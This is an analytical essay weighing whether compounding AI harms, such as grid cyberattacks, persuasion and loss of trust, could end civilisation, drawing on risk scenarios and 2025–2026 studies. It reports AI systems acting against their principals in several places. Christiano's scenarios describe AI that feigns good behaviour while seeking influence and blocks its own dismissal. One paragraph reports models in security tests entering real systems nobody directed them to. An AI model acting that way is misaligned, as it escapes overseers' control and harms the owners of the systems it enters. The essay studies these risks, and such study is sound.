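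In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar loss of control, which he called "going out with a whimper". He argued that machine learning makes it easier to achieve goals that people can measure, which are often poor substitutes for the goals they care about. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might prevent crime at first, but later hide its failures and intimidate people who complain. People would correct such problems for a while, until the systems became too complicated for them to understand. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

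Christiano also described "going out with a bang". Some AI systems might learn to seek influence and behave well only while that helped them gain it. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems would fail and make the disturbance worse, causing others to fail. This closely resembles the side branch of the perfect storm in which AI errors spread during the crisis, but his survivors would have to rebuild among powerful AI systems they could not get rid of.

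In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why delegation might become irreversible. He imagined handing the world's work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other workforce, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees that an organisation can keep the legal right to switch off a system it cannot manage without, but adds that backup systems, human experts and rehearsed changeovers can keep delegation reversible. These are ordinary precautions, but they cost money, and a company under heavy competition may be tempted to drop them.

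The strongest doubts about this ending concern who would lose power. A forum post from August 2025, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose their wages and political influence. But it argues that some people would still own the companies and run the governments, and that if their AI systems were truthful and did what they wanted, those systems would warn them before they lost control. The leading countries and AI companies are also few enough that their heads could probably reach an agreement. The post's rough guess is that the disempowerment of all humans, despite AI that does what people intend, is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

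Ownership may be less secure than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which had most of the advantages at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were also human, so the example shows that one elite can replace another rather than that all humans can lose power. Bales therefore considers concentrated power the better-supported ending, and loss of control more plausible if AI systems are at least somewhat untrustworthy.

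### The benefits left out

The main objection to the polycrisis model is that it leaves out effects that could offset the harms. AI might detect phishing emails and disinformation as well as produce them, and it might help governments work better. A polycrisis might also make people more wary of a takeover. Bales mentions these possibilities but sets them aside because he wants to understand the futures in which AI goes most badly wrong, where he expects the harms to outweigh the benefits. He recognises that the model therefore depends on the benefits not preventing the harms, and he thinks this plausible enough to explore what would follow.

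The reply comes close to choosing the futures in which the model is true, without any indication of how common they are. Jedlička complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit include only feedback that increases risk. The complaint partly applies to Bales too, since he names some of the opposing effects but never weighs them against the effects that increase risk.

The omission matters most for response capacity. Increasing that capacity should make every harm easier to manage, if losing it makes every harm worse. An AI system that helped officials spot an epidemic early, or helped opposing parties agree on the facts, would have benefits as wide-ranging as the damage Bales fears. If further work shows that the risk calls for action, he tentatively advises limiting the concentration of power and protecting society's ability to reflect and cooperate.

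## The sceptical views: societies adapt, and only extreme hazards end civilizations

Sceptics doubt compounding scenarios for two different reasons. Some expect people and institutions to adapt to AI fast enough to prevent a general breakdown. Others expect many harms to go uncorrected, but think that only something far more destructive, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a misaligned superintelligence, can permanently end a civilization. A person can hold either view without the other. For example, someone convinced that AI will permanently degrade public debate may still doubt that this could destroy a society.

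### Why societies might adapt in time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of the adaptation argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies enormously but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products from them, and people and organisations adopting those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but they argue that AI mostly helps or harms people once it is in use, so its effects arrive at the slower pace of adoption.

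Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same slowness with AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption was slower still where mistakes do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Organisations have good reason to be cautious. A tool for predicting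 sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis.

Slow adoption gives regulators time to respond. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that public alarm about job losses, deepfake scams and autonomous weapons could also push governments to act, since these harms would be visible long before anyone built a superintelligence. Kraus is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone and that humanity is bad at responding to shocks. The point applies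 at least as well to the perfect storm scenario, where the harms are visible for years before the blackout.

Writers on existential risk seldom examine such responses. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or what people might do to change the outcome. Kasirzadeh pays much more attention to infrastructure and politics than most of this literature, but in her scenario she also neglects how people respond.

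Narayanan and Kapoor take the harms in the perfect storm seriously. Their own list of likely harms includes mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations, a polluted information ecosystem and the erosion of social trust, and they think these deserve more attention than an AI takeover. They say Kasirzadeh's scenario depends heavily on attackers, while they worry more about companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests. They consider such risks extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential".

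They give little argument for that last judgement. The closest they come is the example of the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and rapid urbanization, and also socialism in response. This is a fair example of a society reorganising itself under strain, but it is only one example, and that society faced no threat comparable to someone cutting off a continent's electricity.

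### Resilience has to be built

On this view, societies have to work to adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want serious reform of the institutions that people rely on for stability. Narayanan is more reassuring about society's readiness for catastrophic risks in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*: "We have work to do but we're on track."

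Like Kasirzadeh, these sceptics therefore think the outcome depends on how resilient a society is when a shock comes, but they disagree with her about whether people will build resilience faster than AI erodes it. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, setting up early warning systems and requiring organisations to report AI failures. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a flaw in one widely used model would expose every product built on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Windows.

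Defenders of the compounding view have a good reply in Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison of cars with social media. When a car is dangerous, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Even so, today's safety standards took over a century to develop. Social media harms are much harder to trace, researchers still dispute them, and regulators have been slow to act. Most of the background harms in the perfect storm look more like social media harms. For example, no one can identify the fake video that made a voter stop believing the news. If people correct a harm only after they can see its cause, they may be much worse at protecting themselves from a loss of trust than from faulty machines.

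Slow adoption is also less reassuring when the harm itself is slow. The perfect storm takes well over a decade to develop, so it doesn't depend on AI transforming the economy quickly. Attackers can also adopt AI before defenders do. A criminal gang can start using a new tool the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a year to test the software that would protect it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem, since they count a sudden improvement in attackers' abilities among the shocks that a resilient society must be able to absorb.

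Their evidence on adoption is also ageing. In 2025 they predicted that AI would continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky's *Load-Bearing* (2026) seriously challenges this prediction, finding that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects slow diffusion, but it is mainly about superintelligence, so one can accept its criticism without believing that lesser harms compound.

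*The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026) attacks the idea of adaptation more broadly. It argues that each new technology produces a shock because people find its destructive uses sooner than its constructive ones, and that laws and social norms normally absorb the shock over time. In its view, society can no longer do this consistently. It points to social media and engineered junk food, which it blames for rising obesity. These are plausible examples of harms that institutions have failed for decades to correct. But neither has brought any country close to collapse, so they fit equally well with Narayanan and Kapoor's position that damage can be severe and lasting without being existential.

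Bales's argument about response capacity is harder to answer, because it concerns harm to the institutions that would have to adapt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that institutions can improve every year and still fall further behind if the demands on them grow faster. Institutions have learned to regulate aviation and medicine successfully, but that doesn't guarantee they will learn quickly enough this time.

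### Risk factors and causes

The other sceptical position is to doubt that a distrustful, unequal and closely watched society could end permanently without an extreme hazard, even if nobody repaired the lost trust.

Ord's understanding of a catastrophe as a single decisive event seems to support this doubt but can't confirm it, because it excludes accumulated harms by definition, whatever condition they leave humanity in. His broader definition of existential risk includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, however they come about. He also treats lesser harms as risk factors.

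Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply this idea to AI that falls well short of human-level intelligence. They trace how its effects could make recognised hazards worse:

- Rivalry over AI could raise tensions between great powers, making nuclear or biological war more likely.
- The same rivalry could tempt developers to neglect safety while building more advanced AI, and divert money and attention from other dangers.
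- Disinformation and polarisation could make people less willing to accept vaccines or act on climate change, and legislators less able to compromise.
- AI could help malicious people design dangerous pathogens.

In this account cyberattacks matter only through their effect on relations between states, whereas in the perfect storm a cyberattack starts the whole crisis. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank tension between states as the effect that most needs research, because it bears on five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. They warn that this ranking is speculative, since they counted the connections without measuring their strength.

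Whether a harm is a risk factor or a cause makes a practical difference. Suppose the chance that an engineered pandemic ends civilization this century is 1 per cent, and that distrust created by AI doubles it to 2 per cent. If governments then prevented anyone from making such a pathogen, the whole 2 per cent would vanish, including the part due to distrust. But if distrust and the other AI harms could also end civilization by themselves, that risk would remain even without engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or superintelligence, and governments that had concentrated on those extreme hazards would have missed it.

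The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers could show that distrust is a risk factor for pandemics by checking whether distrustful people refuse vaccines. To show that distrust is part of an independent cause of collapse, they would have to establish every step from distrust to a world that never recovers.

AI harms can be important even if they are only a risk factor. Suppose five hazards each had a 1 per cent chance of ending civilization, and AI harms raised each chance to 1.5 per cent. The harms would add about 2.5 percentage points in total, more than any single hazard contributed to begin with. A sceptic of this kind might therefore spend as much on protecting public trust as Kasirzadeh would, though probably not at the expense of pandemic defences.

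Kasirzadeh could reply that the weaker a society already is, the less extreme a hazard has to be to end it. This is a good reason not to draw up a fixed list of hazards that can end civilization, but it doesn't show that a society could become weak enough for a blackout to end it. And if the wars near the end of the perfect storm scenario turned nuclear, the sceptic could reasonably claim the scenario as an example of the risk-factor view, since nuclear weapons would do the final damage.

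Bales has a stronger reply, because the main outcomes he describes do not require mass death or ruined infrastructure. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen concede this point for surveillance, which could help a repressive regime make itself permanent. The claim that only extreme hazards can do existential damage is therefore much more plausible for extinction and collapse than for lasting tyranny.

### An argument for every step

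*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, breaks a typical route to existential catastrophe into stages. An AI-related hazard has serious effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, a civilization-scale catastrophe follows, and people then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each transition requires its own argument, a standard that all these positions should have to meet. Evidence that AI helps hackers, for example, supports the first stage but has almost no bearing on the last.

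Anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent must explain what would prevent recovery. Showing that a society hasn't recovered after 50 years is not enough, because it might recover after 200. The perfect storm scenario includes some account of every stage in its sequence except the last, in which the collapse becomes permanent.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish failures that share a cause from failures where one causes another. A hospital and a bank that use the same faulty AI model may both break down on the same day without either affecting the other. If the bank's failure leaves the hospital unable to pay its suppliers, one failure has caused another, and only this second case is evidence that harms make one another worse.

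Their accounting can be written as a short formula:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without C)

C is a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome if C happens. If the chance of C were 10 per cent and Q were 95 per cent, the first term would be 0.5 per cent. The last term covers routes to an existential outcome without such a catastrophe, including a gradual and permanent loss of human control.

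These views differ over the terms of the formula. People who trust in adaptation mainly think P(C) is low. Those who think only extreme hazards end civilizations can accept a fairly high P(C), as long as Q stays close to 100 per cent for anything short of nuclear war or something comparable. Kasirzadeh's argument works only if P(C) is high enough, and Q low enough, to matter. Bales can rely partly on the last term, since concentrated power and loss of control might arise without any single catastrophe.

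Defenders of the compounding view can accept the demand for separate arguments but object to treating the safeguards as independent. If three safeguards each fail in 10 per cent of crises, and do so independently, all three will fail together once in a thousand crises. But if all three depend on a communications network that goes down in 5 per cent of crises, they will fail together at least 50 times as often. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that protections which look separate may share a weakness. This is probably the best general argument for the compounding view, although someone still has to find the shared weaknesses in real power grids, markets and governments.

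The same demand applies to extreme hazards. Even a disaster that killed billions would not kill everyone, because people live in many places and don't all depend on the same infrastructure. Someone who says that a nuclear war would permanently end civilization, but a worldwide blackout would not, has to explain why survivors could rebuild after the blackout but not after the war.

### The questions in dispute

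The compounding view and the two sceptical views part on these questions:

1. **Can people using AI black out several continents at once?** Adaptation would count for a great deal here if defenders could keep outages local and short.
2. **Does AI manipulation destroy the trust that people need in a crisis?** If it does, the case for adaptation weakens, but distrust could still be only a risk factor.
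3. **Does AI surveillance help to break societies down, or does it hold them in place?** Firmer control would count against Kasirzadeh's ending and in favour of one of Bales's.
4. **Can job losses and market crashes feed on themselves?** The answer depends on whether governments and central banks can interrupt the process.
5. **Do blackouts and crashes lead to disorder, war and permanent collapse?** Sceptics of the risk-factor kind expect recovery unless an extreme hazard intervenes.
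6. **Which interactions does the outcome depend on?** If the same catastrophe would happen without them, the compounding view adds little.

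## Can AI-enabled attacks black out several continents?

The crisis in the perfect storm scenario begins with a cyberattack that cuts power to billions of people on three continents. Nothing close to this has ever happened. The attackers would have to break into the companies that run the grids, use that access to cut power on several separate grids at about the same time, and keep it off for weeks. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how long the blackout lasts, but the later steps in her scenario need a long one, because riots and wars take longer to develop than engineers usually take to restore a grid.

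Splitting a scenario up like this can reveal its *bottlenecks*, the steps that every route to the outcome must pass through. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and have tried it mainly on cyberattacks. They calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts an attack, the chance that every step succeeds, and the damage if they all do. They warn that there is little data on harm that AI has already caused. This is a problem here too, because most of the evidence from 2026 concerns how often people attack and how easily they get in, and much less concerns damage.

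### Getting in

Breaking into computer networks became much easier in 2026, but attacks did not increase immediately. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

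According to the NCSC, attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploit long-known weaknesses, and for now defenders can easily detect them. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

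The FBI gave a similar warning on 5 December. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reported that attackers had been using AI against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Attackers used one automated tool against energy companies and other targets from August onwards. The FBI calls these tools "super intelligence" only because a presidential order requires it to use that term for AI. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a short summary of the warning, the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents, and people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

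During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also got into real-world systems that nobody had directed them to enter, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents suggest that a serious breach could begin without a human attacker. They are weak evidence that AI might cause a worldwide blackout, though, because an agent that strays outside a test has no evident reason to prepare a coordinated attack on power grids.

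The newest models can also defeat strong defences, at least in simulation. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no planted weakness. Despite its name, Zero Energy is a fictional research company, not a power company. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

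AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It also expects open models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, to catch up during 2027. The perfect storm is set in 2040, so it seems reasonable to grant that attackers could get into many power companies by then.

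### Cutting the power

Industrial control systems operate a power company's switches and generators, so breaking into its office computers does not cut power. These control systems differ from one plant to the next, and an attacker has to understand what a command will do at a particular site. Few people have this knowledge, but AI may be making it more common.

In October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen published a test in which AI agents had to navigate unfamiliar industrial systems in an isolated laboratory. The agents met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes, according to Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026). They took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of a network to its industrial controls.

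The security company Frenos instead asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three models produced complete plans in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, but three that Frenos considered frontier models did so in only 18 to 32 per cent (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). The best open model from outside the United States succeeded 36 per cent of the time. Frenos did not name the models, so its figures are hard to check, and a plan may fail when someone tries to carry it out.

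Real attacks on power systems have done far less damage than these tests might lead one to expect:

| Event | Who lost power | Time to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack in Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours |
| Cyberattack in Ukraine, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv, using about a fifth of the city's power | About 1 hour |
| Cyberattack in Poland, December 2025 | Nobody | Not applicable |
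| Grid failure in Spain and Portugal, April 2025 (no attack) | About 60 million people | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |

The 2015 attackers struck three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. They had to keep operating some equipment manually for months because the attack had damaged the control systems, but customers had electricity in the meantime. A year later, attackers hit a single transmission substation near Kyiv.

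The Polish attack, on 29 December 2025, reached many more sites. During severe winter weather, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They disrupted communications and affected industrial equipment, but electricity generation and heating continued, as Paganini reported in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (2026). Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, blamed a group with links to Russia's security service, the FSB. The security companies ESET and Dragos had named a different Russia-linked group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

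Poland's experience shows that attackers who gain access may still be far from causing a blackout. It also suggests that the public record is incomplete. CERT Polska (2026) disclosed only in August that attackers had hit a second heat and power plant in the same month as the first. The investigation took more than three months and found a method of entry that nobody had seen before. If a national team needs that long to understand one intrusion, attackers could already have access to other plants without the operators knowing.

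Hackers cut power before today's AI existed. Their known successful attacks affected at most a few hundred thousand customers for a few hours. AI could let less skilled groups repeat such attacks, but the perfect storm scenario requires an attack that reaches thousands of times as many people.

### Hitting separate grids at once

An attacker might not have to disable every power station, because in a large grid some failures can cause others. At 12:32 on 28 April 2025, power stations in Spain began to disconnect. The collapse took about 90 seconds and cut off all power to mainland Spain and Portugal, according to Digital Substation. It affected about 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

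No attack caused this blackout. In a final report published in March by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), an expert panel found that several factors interacted to cause it, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and power stations that disconnected in quick succession. The blackout is the best technical support for the start of the crisis sequence because it shows that a grid under strain can turn a limited disturbance into a total blackout before anyone has time to intervene.

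But the blackout stopped near the French border. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* mentions only brief disturbances in a small area of south-west France, although Spain and France belong to the same continental grid. When conditions in one region become dangerous, automatic equipment disconnects it to protect the rest, even if that region loses power.

A disturbance is even less likely to spread between separate grids. Alternating current keeps every generator within a grid in step, so trouble at one affects the others. The eastern United States, the western United States and Texas each have their own grid, as do Britain and continental Europe. The connections between these grids mostly use direct current, which can carry power without keeping the two sides in step. No power line joins Europe to North America, so an attacker who wanted to black out both would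 have to succeed against each separately.

The number of successful attacks needed to leave two billion people without power would depend on the size of the grids attacked. It would take more than 30 simultaneous blackouts the size of the Iberian one, but fewer if the attacks hit larger grids. In July 2012, a single failure in India cut off more than 600 million people, most of whom had power again within a day.

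Companies also use different equipment and software, so a technique that works against one may fail against another. Preparing many attacks takes time, and someone may notice before they are ready. Suppose attackers must prepare inside 20 companies for six months, and each company has a 5 per cent chance of discovering them in any month. If discoveries are independent, the chance that all 20 intrusions stay hidden is about 0.2 per cent. If AI shortens the preparation to one month, the chance rises to about 36 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why faster preparation could matter more for a worldwide blackout than for a local one. They also show why companies should warn one another promptly, since one discovery could then expose the rest.

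Shared software could make the attacker's task easier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. If many grids relied on one product with a serious flaw, the differences between them would offer much less protection, as Narayanan and Kapoor's example of worms on Windows computers suggests. But the CrowdStrike failure caused no large blackout, and crashing the computers around a grid isn't enough to black it out if the equipment that controls the current keeps working.

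It is also unclear who would want to black out three continents. States are behind 75 per cent of cyberattacks on British infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change attackers' fundamental goals. A government might want to cut off an enemy's electricity during a war, but it would have much less reason to cut off its own trading partners, and many of the countries it attacked could retaliate. Criminals usually want money, and a company can't easily pay them when its banks have no power.

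A group that wanted general destruction would have a motive for such an attack, and an AI system pursuing its own goal might too. But an AI that could plan and carry out the attack by itself would fit the decisive hypothesis better than the accumulative one. The perfect storm scenario seems to require either an unusually reckless attacker or a weapon that spreads far beyond its intended target.

### Attackers and defenders

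An AI system that finds a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that needs to fix it, as the Federation of American Scientists points out in *Converging Risks* (2026). Whether AI makes grids less secure depends on who uses it first and who can act on what it finds.

The NCSC has made seemingly contradictory statements about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. In September David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, whose automated systems were not yet reliable enough. In November the agency said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Defenders own their networks, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. Both statements can be true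 if attackers have the advantage now and defenders can gain it later. The agency warned that defenders would not gain it without investment and discipline.

Some of that investment has begun. In a British government pilot, AI found hundreds of potential security issues in official networks, including critical ones. The government has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

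Power companies will probably benefit more slowly than software companies. The Linux project can fix more than a thousand flaws in a month, but a utility has to install the fixes, and Sabin notes that testing or upgrading an industrial system can interrupt an essential service. Many operators also lack staff and money. AISI's reporting suggests that open models trail the most advanced ones by four to six months. Defenders with early access to the advanced models could use that time to find and fix flaws, but six months is short for a company whose control equipment may stay in service for decades.

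The Federation of American Scientists proposes delaying broad access to AI capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening AI for cyber defence. The delay would give utilities more time to prepare, but it would conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice against restricting powerful AI to a few companies, unless utilities and independent researchers also had early access.

AI will probably make cyber break-ins at power companies more common over the next few years. The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure will use AI-powered malware by 2028. But power companies can also protect the electricity supply by preparing for break-ins they fail to prevent. Manual switches, spare parts and crews who have practised restarting a grid remain useful even if attackers are better at using AI.

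### Keeping the power off

After a total blackout, most power stations need outside electricity to restart. Engineers begin with a *black start*, in which stations that can start unaided, such as some hydroelectric plants, power small islands of the network. They then enlarge these islands and join them. Three hours after the Iberian collapse, Spain had eight islands running and had begun to reconnect to the rest of Europe, according to Power Peak Digest. Some early attempts failed and some lines disconnected repeatedly, but Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* calls this a masterstroke for an outage of that size.

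The recovery was fast partly because most of the equipment was intact. Protective devices disconnect a power station before abnormal voltages can wreck it. These disconnections help explain both how a grid can collapse in 90 seconds and how it can return within a day.

A blackout on three continents would take longer to repair because fewer regions would have a working neighbour to draw power from, and engineers would have to work out which readings on their screens they could trust. But crews in different regions could work at the same time, so thirty regions that each needed two days would still need about two days in total, provided that each had enough staff and working communications.

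A blackout lasting weeks would probably require physical damage, especially to large transformers. Transformers raise the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances, then lower it so customers can use it safely. Large ones can weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build most of them to order, and utilities have recently waited two years or more for some. A country that lost many at once could not quickly replace them, particularly if other countries needed new ones too.

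Cyberattacks can damage heavy machinery. In a 2007 US government test, researchers used one to wreck a diesel generator. The security firm Dragos later concluded that the people who attacked Kyiv's power supply in 2016 had also intended to cause lasting damage, but that this part of their attack had failed. No known cyberattack has destroyed large transformers across a grid.

Even widespread damage to a grid need not leave everyone without power. Operators plan for the loss of any single major component, keep some spares, and can often send electricity by another route. Since October 2022, Russia has attacked Ukraine's power stations and substations with missiles and drones, which destroy equipment far more reliably than software does. Many Ukrainians have had electricity for only part of the day, which has caused great hardship, but operators have repeatedly reconnected the grid and rationed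 the remaining power. Ukraine's experience suggests that a badly damaged grid is more likely to deliver too little power than none, although Ukraine has had foreign help that would be scarce in a worldwide blackout.

Attackers could also try to bring the grid down again each time engineers restored it. The usual defence is to disconnect the compromised control systems and operate equipment by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015. This requires enough trained people and switches that still work manually. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky find that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, which is worrying because a utility that relies on AI for routine operation may eventually lose the staff and skills to manage without it.

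The least plausible part of this step in the scenario is keeping the power off for weeks. Hackers have broken into power companies many times and have cut power at least twice. Nobody has attacked grids on several continents at once, but faster AI and shared software could conceivably make this possible. A long outage depends much more on physical damage, which better hacking tools do not make easy to cause in hundreds of places.

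Kasirzadeh could reply that the attackers don't have to do all of this, since the distrust and disorder in steps 4 and 5 would prolong the blackout. But if a few thousand engineers can restart a grid within a day or two, distrust and disorder have little time to stop them, unless crews refuse to work or cannot reach the substations.

The risk of a weeks-long outage would deserve much more concern if a cyberattack destroyed transformers or generators at several sites despite their protective equipment. The same is true if operators failed to restart a grid without their digital systems in a realistic exercise, or if someone discovered a flaw that would let attackers cause lasting damage to equipment in many countries. Another break-in at a power company, even a well-defended one, would add very little to the evidence for such an outage.

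## Does AI manipulation destroy the trust that crisis response needs?

Police, hospitals and water companies need people to trust them enough to cooperate, whereas engineers can restart a power grid without the public's trust. In step 4 of Kasirzadeh's perfect storm scenario, too few people cooperate because of years of deepfakes and targeted disinformation before the blackout.

To disrupt crisis response by destroying trust, AI has to change people's beliefs in ways that make them generally distrustful of the authorities or of one another, and that distrust has to stop them from cooperating in an emergency. Researchers have good evidence that AI can persuade people, but this doesn't show that the persuasion causes general distrust or that distrust prevents cooperation. People can believe something false without becoming distrustful, and distrustful people may still cooperate, for example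 by queuing calmly for water.

### How well AI persuades

The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), collected 76,977 responses from adults in Britain who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, then rated their agreement again. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved participants' opinions almost 12 points relative to a control group. Conversations were also 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model.

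Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, which counts against the perfect storm scenario, where propagandists rely on tailored messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring in the United States. Unlike the British team, they found no clear gain from conversation either.

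Many of the claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would get about 30 per cent of its claims wrong, compared with 16 per cent on average. But the falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

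A related study in *Nature*, by Lin and colleagues, dealt with candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that after about six minutes, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a rating scale. Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump. The shifts averaged about ten points in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. These points don't measure vote share. Only about one in 25 American participants said they had changed how they intended to vote, compared with about one in ten in Canada and Poland,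 according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They seem to have won by writing more, since they produced 294-word replies almost instantly while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When an AI was limited to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

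Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could get UK adults to sign real petitions. It raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A propagandist who wants a riot may therefore only need to rouse people who are already angry. But getting someone to defy a curfew is much harder than getting them to sign a petition, which is quick and safe.

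### How long it lasts and how many people it reaches

Most of the effect fades within months:

| What AI tried to change | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Views on UK political issues, 2024–25 | 9.4 points on average | 36 to 42 per cent after a month, for one model |
| Support for US presidential candidates, 2024 | 2 to 4 points | About a third after a month |
| Views on UK policies, 2025–26 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after about 10 months |
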